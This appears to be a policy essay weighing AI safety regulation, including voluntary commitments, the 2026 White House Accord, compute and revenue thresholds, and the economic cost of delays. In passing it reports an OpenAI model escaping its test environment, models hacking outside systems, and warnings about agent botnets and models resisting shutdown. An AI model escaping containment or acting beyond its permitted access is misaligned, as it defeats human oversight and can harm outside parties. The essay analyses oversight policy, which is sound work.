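The objection to an antitrust exemption is that it would license a cartel, as Marc Andreessen warned in 2023. If three companies were each spending $50 billion a year to train their next generation of models, agreeing to wait a year would save them $150 billion in total. Their customers would keep paying for the old models because nobody would be selling better ones. The companies would therefore have a reason to want this deal even if AI were harmless.

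Congress could guard against this by exempting only agreements about safety tests, security and delays at a published danger threshold. It could also forbid any discussion of prices, let the exemption expire after a few years, and require an agency to approve each agreement. But an agency able to judge whether a delay was justified could also set a legal limit, which would bind even companies that refused to join an agreement.

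### How companies kept their earlier promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. They promised to have their models tested before release, to protect model weights, and to report publicly on what their systems could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was little more than half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security would also score zero if it never described that security publicly, so the study doesn't prove that the companies broke their promises,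 but it does show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether they had kept them.

Companies made stronger promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, and later 20, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

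METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. That month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and took several weeks to publish a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied.

Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, sometimes explicitly to account for competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

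Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its policy's commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself unilaterally while competitors were advancing quickly. Anthropic now promised a delay mainly if it was leading the race and the danger was significant, much as Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict.

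Companies have also tightened their frameworks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover the risk that a model might resist being directed or shut down. But companies choose these safeguards themselves and can remove them if they become expensive.

Some voluntary arrangements are too secret for outsiders to judge. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to President Trump on 9 September, asked him to publish the government's new framework for reviewing frontier models. Companies take part in these reviews voluntarily, and the process was confidential, so the public could not tell what they had agreed to or whether they were keeping to it.

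### The delays of 2026

The companies did hold back a little in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI paused training in September after one of its models escaped its test environment and reached the internet. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Landymore, Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and no specific security incident prompted the delay.

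Anthropic's delay answers TechRadar's complaint, since the company named a model that would arrive later. Anthropic also gave up something of value, because the length of task that the best models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks at the pace METR measured. OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of restraint, because it followed an accident that any company would have had to investigate. OpenAI's executives had also dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a *New York Times* investigation described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

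Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model helps build its successors, though Amodei acknowledged that he had previously called for 60. The shorter wait shows how competition may limit what a company will do alone.

Sacks can point to these delays as proof that companies don't need a law to slow down, but the delays are short and each company chose its own terms. Nothing prevents a competitor from using the six weeks to catch up, or Anthropic from cancelling the wait if that happens.

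### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft, and Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

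The accord sets out four layers of control. It originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House announced dates that the companies had accepted.

| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; prevent unintended access to other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
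| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord's commitments are loosely worded. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. None of the accord's four layers requires anyone to delay a model, so it does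 little to slow the race.

The last layer relies on directors being willing to confront their own company. OpenAI's board, which governed a nonprofit and had no duty to maximise profit, tried this in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors' stated complaint was that he had not been candid with them, not that the company was moving too fast, but the episode shows how hard it is for a board to overrule a chief executive whom staff and investors support.

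A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, now meets the companies to discuss their progress. The task force can embarrass a company that misses a deadline but cannot fine it under the accord.

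Other laws might apply to a company that lied about complying with the accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims to consumers, and Anthropic's new shareholders could sue if it misled them. A company that openly abandoned the accord would avoid both risks. The government could still retaliate informally, for example by withholding contracts, but it might then punish a company for annoying the president rather than for neglecting safety.

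The signatories wrote that it might "over time" make sense to turn the four steps into law. Basu contrasts Amodei, who called the accord only "a start", with Sacks, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility". On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. If Congress made the four steps compulsory, the result would resemble the Illinois act. An outside auditor would check the company's controls, but nobody could block a model.

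## Whether the rules would entrench the largest firms

An AI law could protect the largest developers from competition only if its duties applied to smaller companies or drove customers away from them. In October 2026, critics thought a bill written by Anthropic would do this.

### Who the rules would cover

The bill was the confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces David Sacks's response, in which he asked whether the draft's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He also said that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so the two sides disagree less about the duties than about who should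 have them. Sacks raised the threshold again on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a hundred times the threshold.

A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations no longer marks the frontier. Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power behind AI, had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that year that 103 to 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed the 10²⁶ threshold used in American state laws.

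A low threshold matters because compliance doesn't cost less for a smaller model. Suppose a 10²⁷ training run costs $1 billion, a 10²⁵ run costs $10 million, and each developer must spend $5 million on tests, reports and an audit. The rules would add 0.5% to the cost of the larger run and 50% to the cost of the smaller one.

The $5 million is a guess. For a rough comparison, a 2021 study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS estimated that a company starting from scratch would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality controls that the EU planned to require for high-risk AI systems, and about €71,000 a year to maintain them. Testing whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons probably costs a good deal more.

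A second test, based on company size, can remove most of this burden. Anthropic's June framework includes one, set at $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, but Sacks's October post mentions only the compute threshold. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If the bill includes the size test, the start-up with the $10 million model owes nothing. By the time it is large enough to be covered, $5 million will be at most 1% of its AI revenue or 0.5% of its research budget. If the bill omits the test, Sacks's criticism is fair, and Congress could fix the problem by adding a sentence that includes the test.

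Other proposals combine the two tests differently. The main rival bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, main duties | 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Anthropic's June framework | 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
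| FRONTIER Act, large developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |

The law firm McGuireWoods expected an earlier federal draft with a $500 million revenue test to affect only a relatively small number of leading developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a June draft, the Great American AI Act, largely shared the states' definition of a large frontier developer but raised the maximum penalty to $1 million a day.

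Anthropic has also raised its proposed cutoff. In July 2025 it proposed covering companies with about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. A year later it proposed a revenue cutoff five times as high. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill's exemptions for start-ups. The higher cutoff and the support for exemptions both count against the charge that Anthropic wants rules that keep new competitors out.

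Sacks's objection fits the European law better, because the EU's 10²⁵ threshold applies to companies of any size. Mistral, a French challenger to the largest firms, lobbied for lighter rules while the EU was negotiating the act, then signed the code of practice in 2025. Investors put €1.7 billion into the company that September, a month after the duties began. The investment is weak evidence that the rules don't deter investors, because the Commission could not yet impose fines.

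### Ways to protect smaller developers

The simplest remedy is to raise the compute threshold, but this could exempt dangerous models as well as harmless ones. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding but would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold. OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. Such models perform better when they use more computing power to answer, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't count that power.

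A threshold could instead rise with the frontier. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule for models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date would apply to 14 to 16 new models each year. This keeps the regulator's workload manageable. But as competitors train bigger models, the threshold could rise past a model that can help someone make a pathogen, even though that model is no less dangerous than before.

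Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but never lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator who wants to expand its authority, but it relies on dangerous models continuing to get more expensive to build, and better algorithms could make them cheaper. Two years is also a long time between reviews. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

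Revenue floors are easier to apply, because companies already keep accounts. Their main weakness is that they can miss a well-funded laboratory with little or no revenue. The FRONTIER Act's main duties apply only to companies that meet both its revenue test and its spending test, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI and earned $40 million would escape them. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory, because meeting either test is enough.

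Companies may also stay small on purpose. In France, many labour rules begin when a firm hires its fiftieth employee, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusual number of firms with just under 50. An AI company could likewise hold its revenue at $499 million, but it would give up growth to avoid a cost of about 1% of revenue. Ten years of 3% inflation would cut the real value of a fixed $500 million threshold by about a quarter, so a legislature that wants to protect start-ups should index the threshold to inflation.

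Dean Ball, who later joined the Trump White House's science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan want to go further and stop using models to determine which companies are regulated. They propose entity-based regulation, which would cover a company based on, for example, its total yearly spending on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their risky products change too quickly for a rule about each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

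Their case rests partly on how hard it is to count training compute. It is unclear whether the total should include computing power used by one model to write practice problems for another, or power spent on a run that fails halfway and starts again. An automated researcher might also discover a design that reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, and the resulting model could fall below the threshold. Developers would have a reason to count in whatever way kept them under the threshold, and regulators would have to audit those counts without making anyone safer.

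Regulating the company would also cover dangers that aren't tied to any one model, such as the theft of research secrets or an insider sabotaging safety systems. Small companies would be exempt, so the rules would place a modest burden on the incumbents.

But the FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation towards its spending tests, so a cautious company would reach them slightly sooner than a careless one. A more serious problem is that a spending test could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training it on a larger model's answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models have some role. The state laws suggest one way to combine these with rules about companies, by requiring anyone above the compute threshold to report serious incidents and reserving the expensive duties for large companies.

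### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the cheapest way for a start-up to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI, but nobody can recall them after release. Exempting these models therefore helps competition most in the cases where it could most damage safety.

In July 2026 Sacks cited Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's start-up, as examples of American companies that had built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. He was objecting to people who called such models tainted by intellectual property theft. He said the label would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026).

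Neither American threshold would have covered the model in his example. A common rule of thumb for the computing power used in training is:

*FLOP = 6 × N × D*

*N* is the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and *D* is the number of words or word fragments it trains on. Moonshot, the developer, reported 32 billion for *N* and about 30.5 trillion for *D* over two rounds of training. That is roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over half of Anthropic's proposed threshold.

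Later open models will probably be larger, which could cause a problem for companies that build on them. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used in the original training run together with any used in a developer's fine-tuning. Read literally, the act might treat a company that slightly adjusts someone else's 10²⁶ model as having a frontier model of its own. The size tests would protect most start-ups, but perhaps not the maker of Cursor, which said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Congress could avoid this by counting only the computing power the company itself added.

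The EU exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. That limit is sensible because AISI found that open models catch up with closed ones at hacking within four to seven months. Testing could also be cheap for the start-ups that depend on these models. If a thousand companies build on one open model, a $5 million test before its release comes to $5,000 per company, and a government that wanted more competition could pay for the test itself.

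No American testing rule would bind a Chinese developer that published its model from China. The United States could forbid American companies to use the model, but criminals would download it anyway, so the ban would mostly hurt start-ups and help the incumbents. If a developer lobbied for such a ban, that would be the best evidence yet that large firms use regulation to keep out competitors. Anthropic's June framework does not call for such a ban, since it applies the same size test whether or not a company publishes its weights.

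### What privacy law did to competition in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how organisations may use personal data, is the best-studied case of a technology rule that helped large companies. It took effect on 25 May 2018.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic, before and after the law took effect. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration in the market rose by 17%.

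Economists usually measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A market split 50%, 30% and 20% among three companies scores 3,800. If the shares changed to 60%, 24% and 16%, the score would rise by about 17%, to 4,432. In the study, much of the increase in concentration came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook.

The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, as websites went back to using more suppliers, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

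Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied smaller businesses in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), following 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how developers decide whether to launch an app and how people choose between apps, they estimated that the law would reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. They did not put a value on the extra privacy, and because most apps are available worldwide, it is hard to find a comparison group that the law did not affect.

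These results are a good argument against imposing frontier duties on everyone. But the GDPR's main duties apply to a two-person app company as well as to Google, so the results are a poor guide to the effects of a law with a $500 million threshold.

Even if the law exempts AI start-ups from audits, they could still lose customers the way small web suppliers did. Websites dropped those suppliers partly because a supplier's mistake could get the website into trouble. A hospital or bank might likewise refuse to buy from an exempt start-up because nobody had checked its model. The start-up would then save $5 million on the audit but lose the customer. A government could reduce this risk by offering small developers a cheap, voluntary version of the audit.

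### Industries that asked for regulation

Other companies asked for federal rules before AI developers did. In three of those cases, the companies benefited from the resulting law, but in quite different ways.

After the First World War, anyone in America could buy a surplus military plane and sell rides in it without a federal licence. Crashes frightened away passengers, investors and insurers, so aircraft makers and airlines lobbied for regulation. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft, investigate accidents and light the air routes. Airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers that year and about 173,000 in 1929. Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight and government mail contracts account for some of that growth, but safer flying benefited both the companies and their passengers.

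Safety rules did not close the airline industry to newcomers. In 1930 the Postmaster General steered mail contracts towards a few large airlines, and a 1938 law required airlines to get permission to serve a route. The airlines had wanted that law too, and it created the barrier Stigler complained about.

The big Chicago packers had valued federal inspection since the 1890s, when they needed it to reassure European governments that had blocked American pork. In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described conditions in their plants, Congress took up a tougher bill. The packers fought requirements to pay for the inspectors and print the canning date on their products, and they won on both points. Taxpayers provided $3 million a year for the inspections.

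The historian Gabriel Kolko later used the episode to argue that big business had shaped the era's reforms for its own benefit. The packers did get a free government stamp, but the public got inspectors who didn't depend on the packers for pay. The packers had also dominated the trade long before 1906, so the law can't explain their size.

Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, supported regulation by the Food and Drug Administration for years. Its competitors called the bill that became law in 2009 the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law restricted advertising, making it harder for new brands to become known. It also required the agency's permission for new tobacco products, while those on sale by 15 February 2007 could stay. A rule that is stricter for newcomers is one of Yandle's warning signs.

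Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found in Philip Morris's internal documents that the company hoped regulation would repair its reputation and improve its position in lawsuits (*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, 2005). Ten years after the tobacco law passed, Philip Morris still had about half the market. The share of American adults who smoked had fallen from about 21% to 14%, continuing an older trend. So the law seems to have hurt competitors by protecting Philip Morris's lead, though public health benefited as the market shrank.

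The AI proposals resemble the meat case most closely. The developers accept inspection in principle but argue about who pays for it and what inspectors may demand. None of the main American proposals gives models already on sale the kind of permanent exemption that the tobacco law gave existing cigarettes. Legislators should be suspicious if such an exemption appears, or if a safety agency gains the power to decide whether the market needs another developer.

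### What the companies lobbied for

On most of the important bills, the large developers have lobbied for lighter rules, not for heavy ones that might keep out competitors.

In a 2022 document, OpenAI told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as inherently high-risk under the AI Act. *Time* obtained the document and published it in June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked California to remove a provision that would have let the state sue before any harm had occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

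The following year, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but the bill was somewhat weaker by the time it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the changes to technology industry lobbying and reports that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions.

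The debate over New York's RAISE Act shows how concern for start-ups can serve larger companies. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that the bill's fines could hurt smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to them. Clark may have misread the bill's reach, but a large developer that wants lower fines for itself will make a more persuasive case by talking about small companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the act after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version.

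Most of the election money supported lighter rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was giving $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who want safety rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who in November co-wrote the memo calling for limits on superintelligence. The committee's first target was Bores. *The New York Times* reported that Meta had set aside another $65 million for state races.

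Anthropic looks like the exception in this record, which is why its leaked bill angered its allies so much. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act on two points.

The FRONTIER Act would require outside evaluators to get a government licence and prove their independence from the AI industry. They could lose the licence if models they approved turned out to be inadequately safe. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects these evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

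The draft would also make a dangerous model hard to stop. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block it, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Hashim says Anthropic's provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

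Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That is hard to reconcile with the company's letter to Newsom on 15 October, the day before the leak, in which it said the state should be able to ask a court to block a risky model's release, internal use or further development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, reports that Anthropic also wanted developers to pay auditors through a state-run fund, rather than directly as its federal draft allowed. In a letter five days later, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but not court orders to block a model.

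Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, and that some of Amodei's newer ideas were not yet ready to become legislation. Mowshowitz replied that a government facing an irreversible danger has to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

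Fear of the government is a plausible motive for these clauses. Officials had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that even executives who had supported deregulation were calling the administration's improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. A company might therefore want courts to protect it from a vindictive president without wanting weak safety rules, but the clauses would also protect it from a careful regulator.

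The record fits corrosive capture much better than entry-barrier capture. The developers have mostly opposed strict bills or softened them, and the proposals they support exempt the start-ups they are accused of trying to keep out. The evidence falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because it is often unclear which company secured which change. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl report from October that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. Nobody can determine the direction of Anthropic's influence without knowing whether it wanted that bill to be stronger or weaker.

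Public criticism changed what Anthropic asked for. Within days of the leak, it conceded that the clause on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks later, Amodei was calling for a federal minimum that states could mostly exceed, and for the government to have the power to block training. Anthropic may have been moving that way already, but its critics could object to the evaluator and court clauses only because someone had leaked the text.

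## What oversight would cost in progress and in competition with China

Rules that leave competition intact could still slow the whole industry. Economists' estimates of this effect elsewhere range from a loss of about 5% of innovation to a loss of more than half.

### What regulation did to innovation in other industries

Some French firms stay just under 50 employees because of labour rules that include duties to set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, investigated whether those firms also invent less. Their data covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to a summary by ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank.

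Firms just below the line were much less likely to innovate, as measured by patents. Because such firms might differ from others for unrelated reasons, the economists also studied how firms responded when their export markets grew. Growing demand normally leads to more patents, but it had much less effect on firms with slightly fewer than 50 employees. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

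If frontier AI lost the same 5.7%, the doubling time that METR measured for AI's time horizon would lengthen from 3.6 months to 3.8. The real effect could be smaller, because Anthropic and OpenAI are far too big to stay below a $500 million threshold, and an audit costs them about the same however much they grow, whereas a French works council costs more with each new employee. The French rules also reduced incremental inventions but not radical ones. But none of the French rules lets an official stop a product, so the study offers little evidence about the effect of a power to block models.

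American drug regulation includes that power. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, most of them outside the United States, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it. Companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. Peltzman found little evidence that the missing drugs were mainly useless. He put the net cost to patients at 5% to 10% of their spending on medicines.

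The law was probably not the only cause. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had looser rules. Some of the decline therefore came from something the two countries shared, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries.

Slow reviews can also come from a lack of staff. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency had to meet deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe took away at most about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, found with colleagues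 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later.

Peltzman's result is probably the best evidence for people who fear that oversight of AI would seriously slow progress. It applies only partly to AI, because the 1962 law added years of trials to prove that drugs worked, and none of the main AI proposals would make developers prove that a model is useful. But losing even two months matters more for AI, because a frontier model may be out of date within a year, while a medicine can sell for decades.

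Too much caution about nuclear power may have killed people. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that reactors had prevented about 1.84 million deaths since 1971, mainly by replacing coal, which pollutes the air. Anything that made reactors too expensive to build therefore led to more deaths. Regulation's share of the expense is less clear. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the rise in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the hardware, such as engineering and supervision. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of the increase.

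A delayed AI model has no obvious equivalent of the coal plant that runs in place of a delayed reactor, since people would mostly keep using last year's model. But American regulators also changed their requirements while reactors were under construction, so builders had to redo work while paying interest on their loans. Letting an agency stop a training run halfway could cause similar waste, though the agency could avoid much of it by publishing its tests before the run starts.

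Flying became much safer under strict regulation without becoming a luxury. Arnold Barnett calculated in *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?* (2020) that a passenger's chance of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in the decade to 1977 to one in 7.9 million in the decade to 2017. Better engines and navigation account for some of the improvement. In 1978 Congress abolished federal control of fares and routes but kept the safety rules, and over the following decades fares fell in real terms and traffic grew. This suggests that the economic controls had held the industry back more than the safety rules had. But aviation regulators could learn from frequent small accidents, and AI regulators might see few of these before the first catastrophe.

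SB 53 and the EU's rules for frontier models are too new for comparable studies. AI progress has not visibly slowed since they took effect, but nobody knows how fast it would have been without them.

Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks in 2023, which offers some evidence of how losing access to a model affects work. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, and that more Italians began using tools to bypass internet blocks. A rule that only delayed a new model would be less disruptive, because people would not lose a tool they already relied on.

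### A break-even calculation

Imagine that a new generation of models would be worth $1 trillion a year to society, and that a rule delays it by 75 days, slightly longer than the 60-day wait Amodei once called for. The delay costs 75/365 of $1 trillion, or about $205 billion. If *V* is the yearly value of the new models, *D* the delay in days and *H* the harm a catastrophe would do, the rule is worth having when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than:

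*V × D ÷ (365 × H)*

If a catastrophe would do $20 trillion of harm, a rule would have to cut its chance by about one percentage point to be worth the delay. A cut from 3% to 1.5% would be enough, but a cut from 3% to 2.5% would not. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cost of the delay | Fall in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $205 billion | 1.0 percentage point |
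| The delay lasts 14 days | $38 billion | 0.2 points |
| The delay lasts a year | $1 trillion | 5 points |
| New models are worth $200 billion a year | $41 billion | 0.2 points |
| New models are worth $3 trillion a year | $616 billion | 3.1 points |
| The catastrophe does $1 trillion of harm | $205 billion | 21 points |
| The catastrophe does $100 trillion of harm | $205 billion | 0.2 points |

Legislators control only the length of the delay, and even that can grow if an agency is short of staff. The cost also depends on whether delays accumulate. Suppose six generations each add $1 trillion a year. If each arrives 75 days late, the total cost is $1.2 trillion. If developers must wait 75 days before starting each training run, the sixth generation arrives 450 days late and the total rises to $4.3 trillion. To justify that cost, the rule would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about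 22 percentage points over the whole period.

Nobody knows what a generation of models is worth. The $30 trillion market that Anthropic claims, which Karpf mentions, is what all its potential customers might spend rather than what one new generation adds. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value they create. By that ratio, models worth $1 trillion a year would bring their developers about $22 billion in extra profit. That is plausible for an industry in which one company was on course for $65 billion in revenue.

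Medicine could make the true value far higher. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so postponing a cure by 75 days would lead to roughly two million deaths. Even if each life is valued at $1 million, far below the American government's figure, the rule would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points to justify the delay.

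Whether patients would get treatments a full 75 days later depends on what is slowing medical progress. If the delayed model is the one that finds the cure, trials start 75 days later and so does the treatment, however long the trials take. If hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, the delay has little effect on patients.

The size of the catastrophe is just as uncertain. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $300 billion, a 75-day delay would have to lower its probability by 68 percentage points to be worthwhile. Preventing that kind of attack is a good reason for better security and testing, but not for making the whole industry wait for months.

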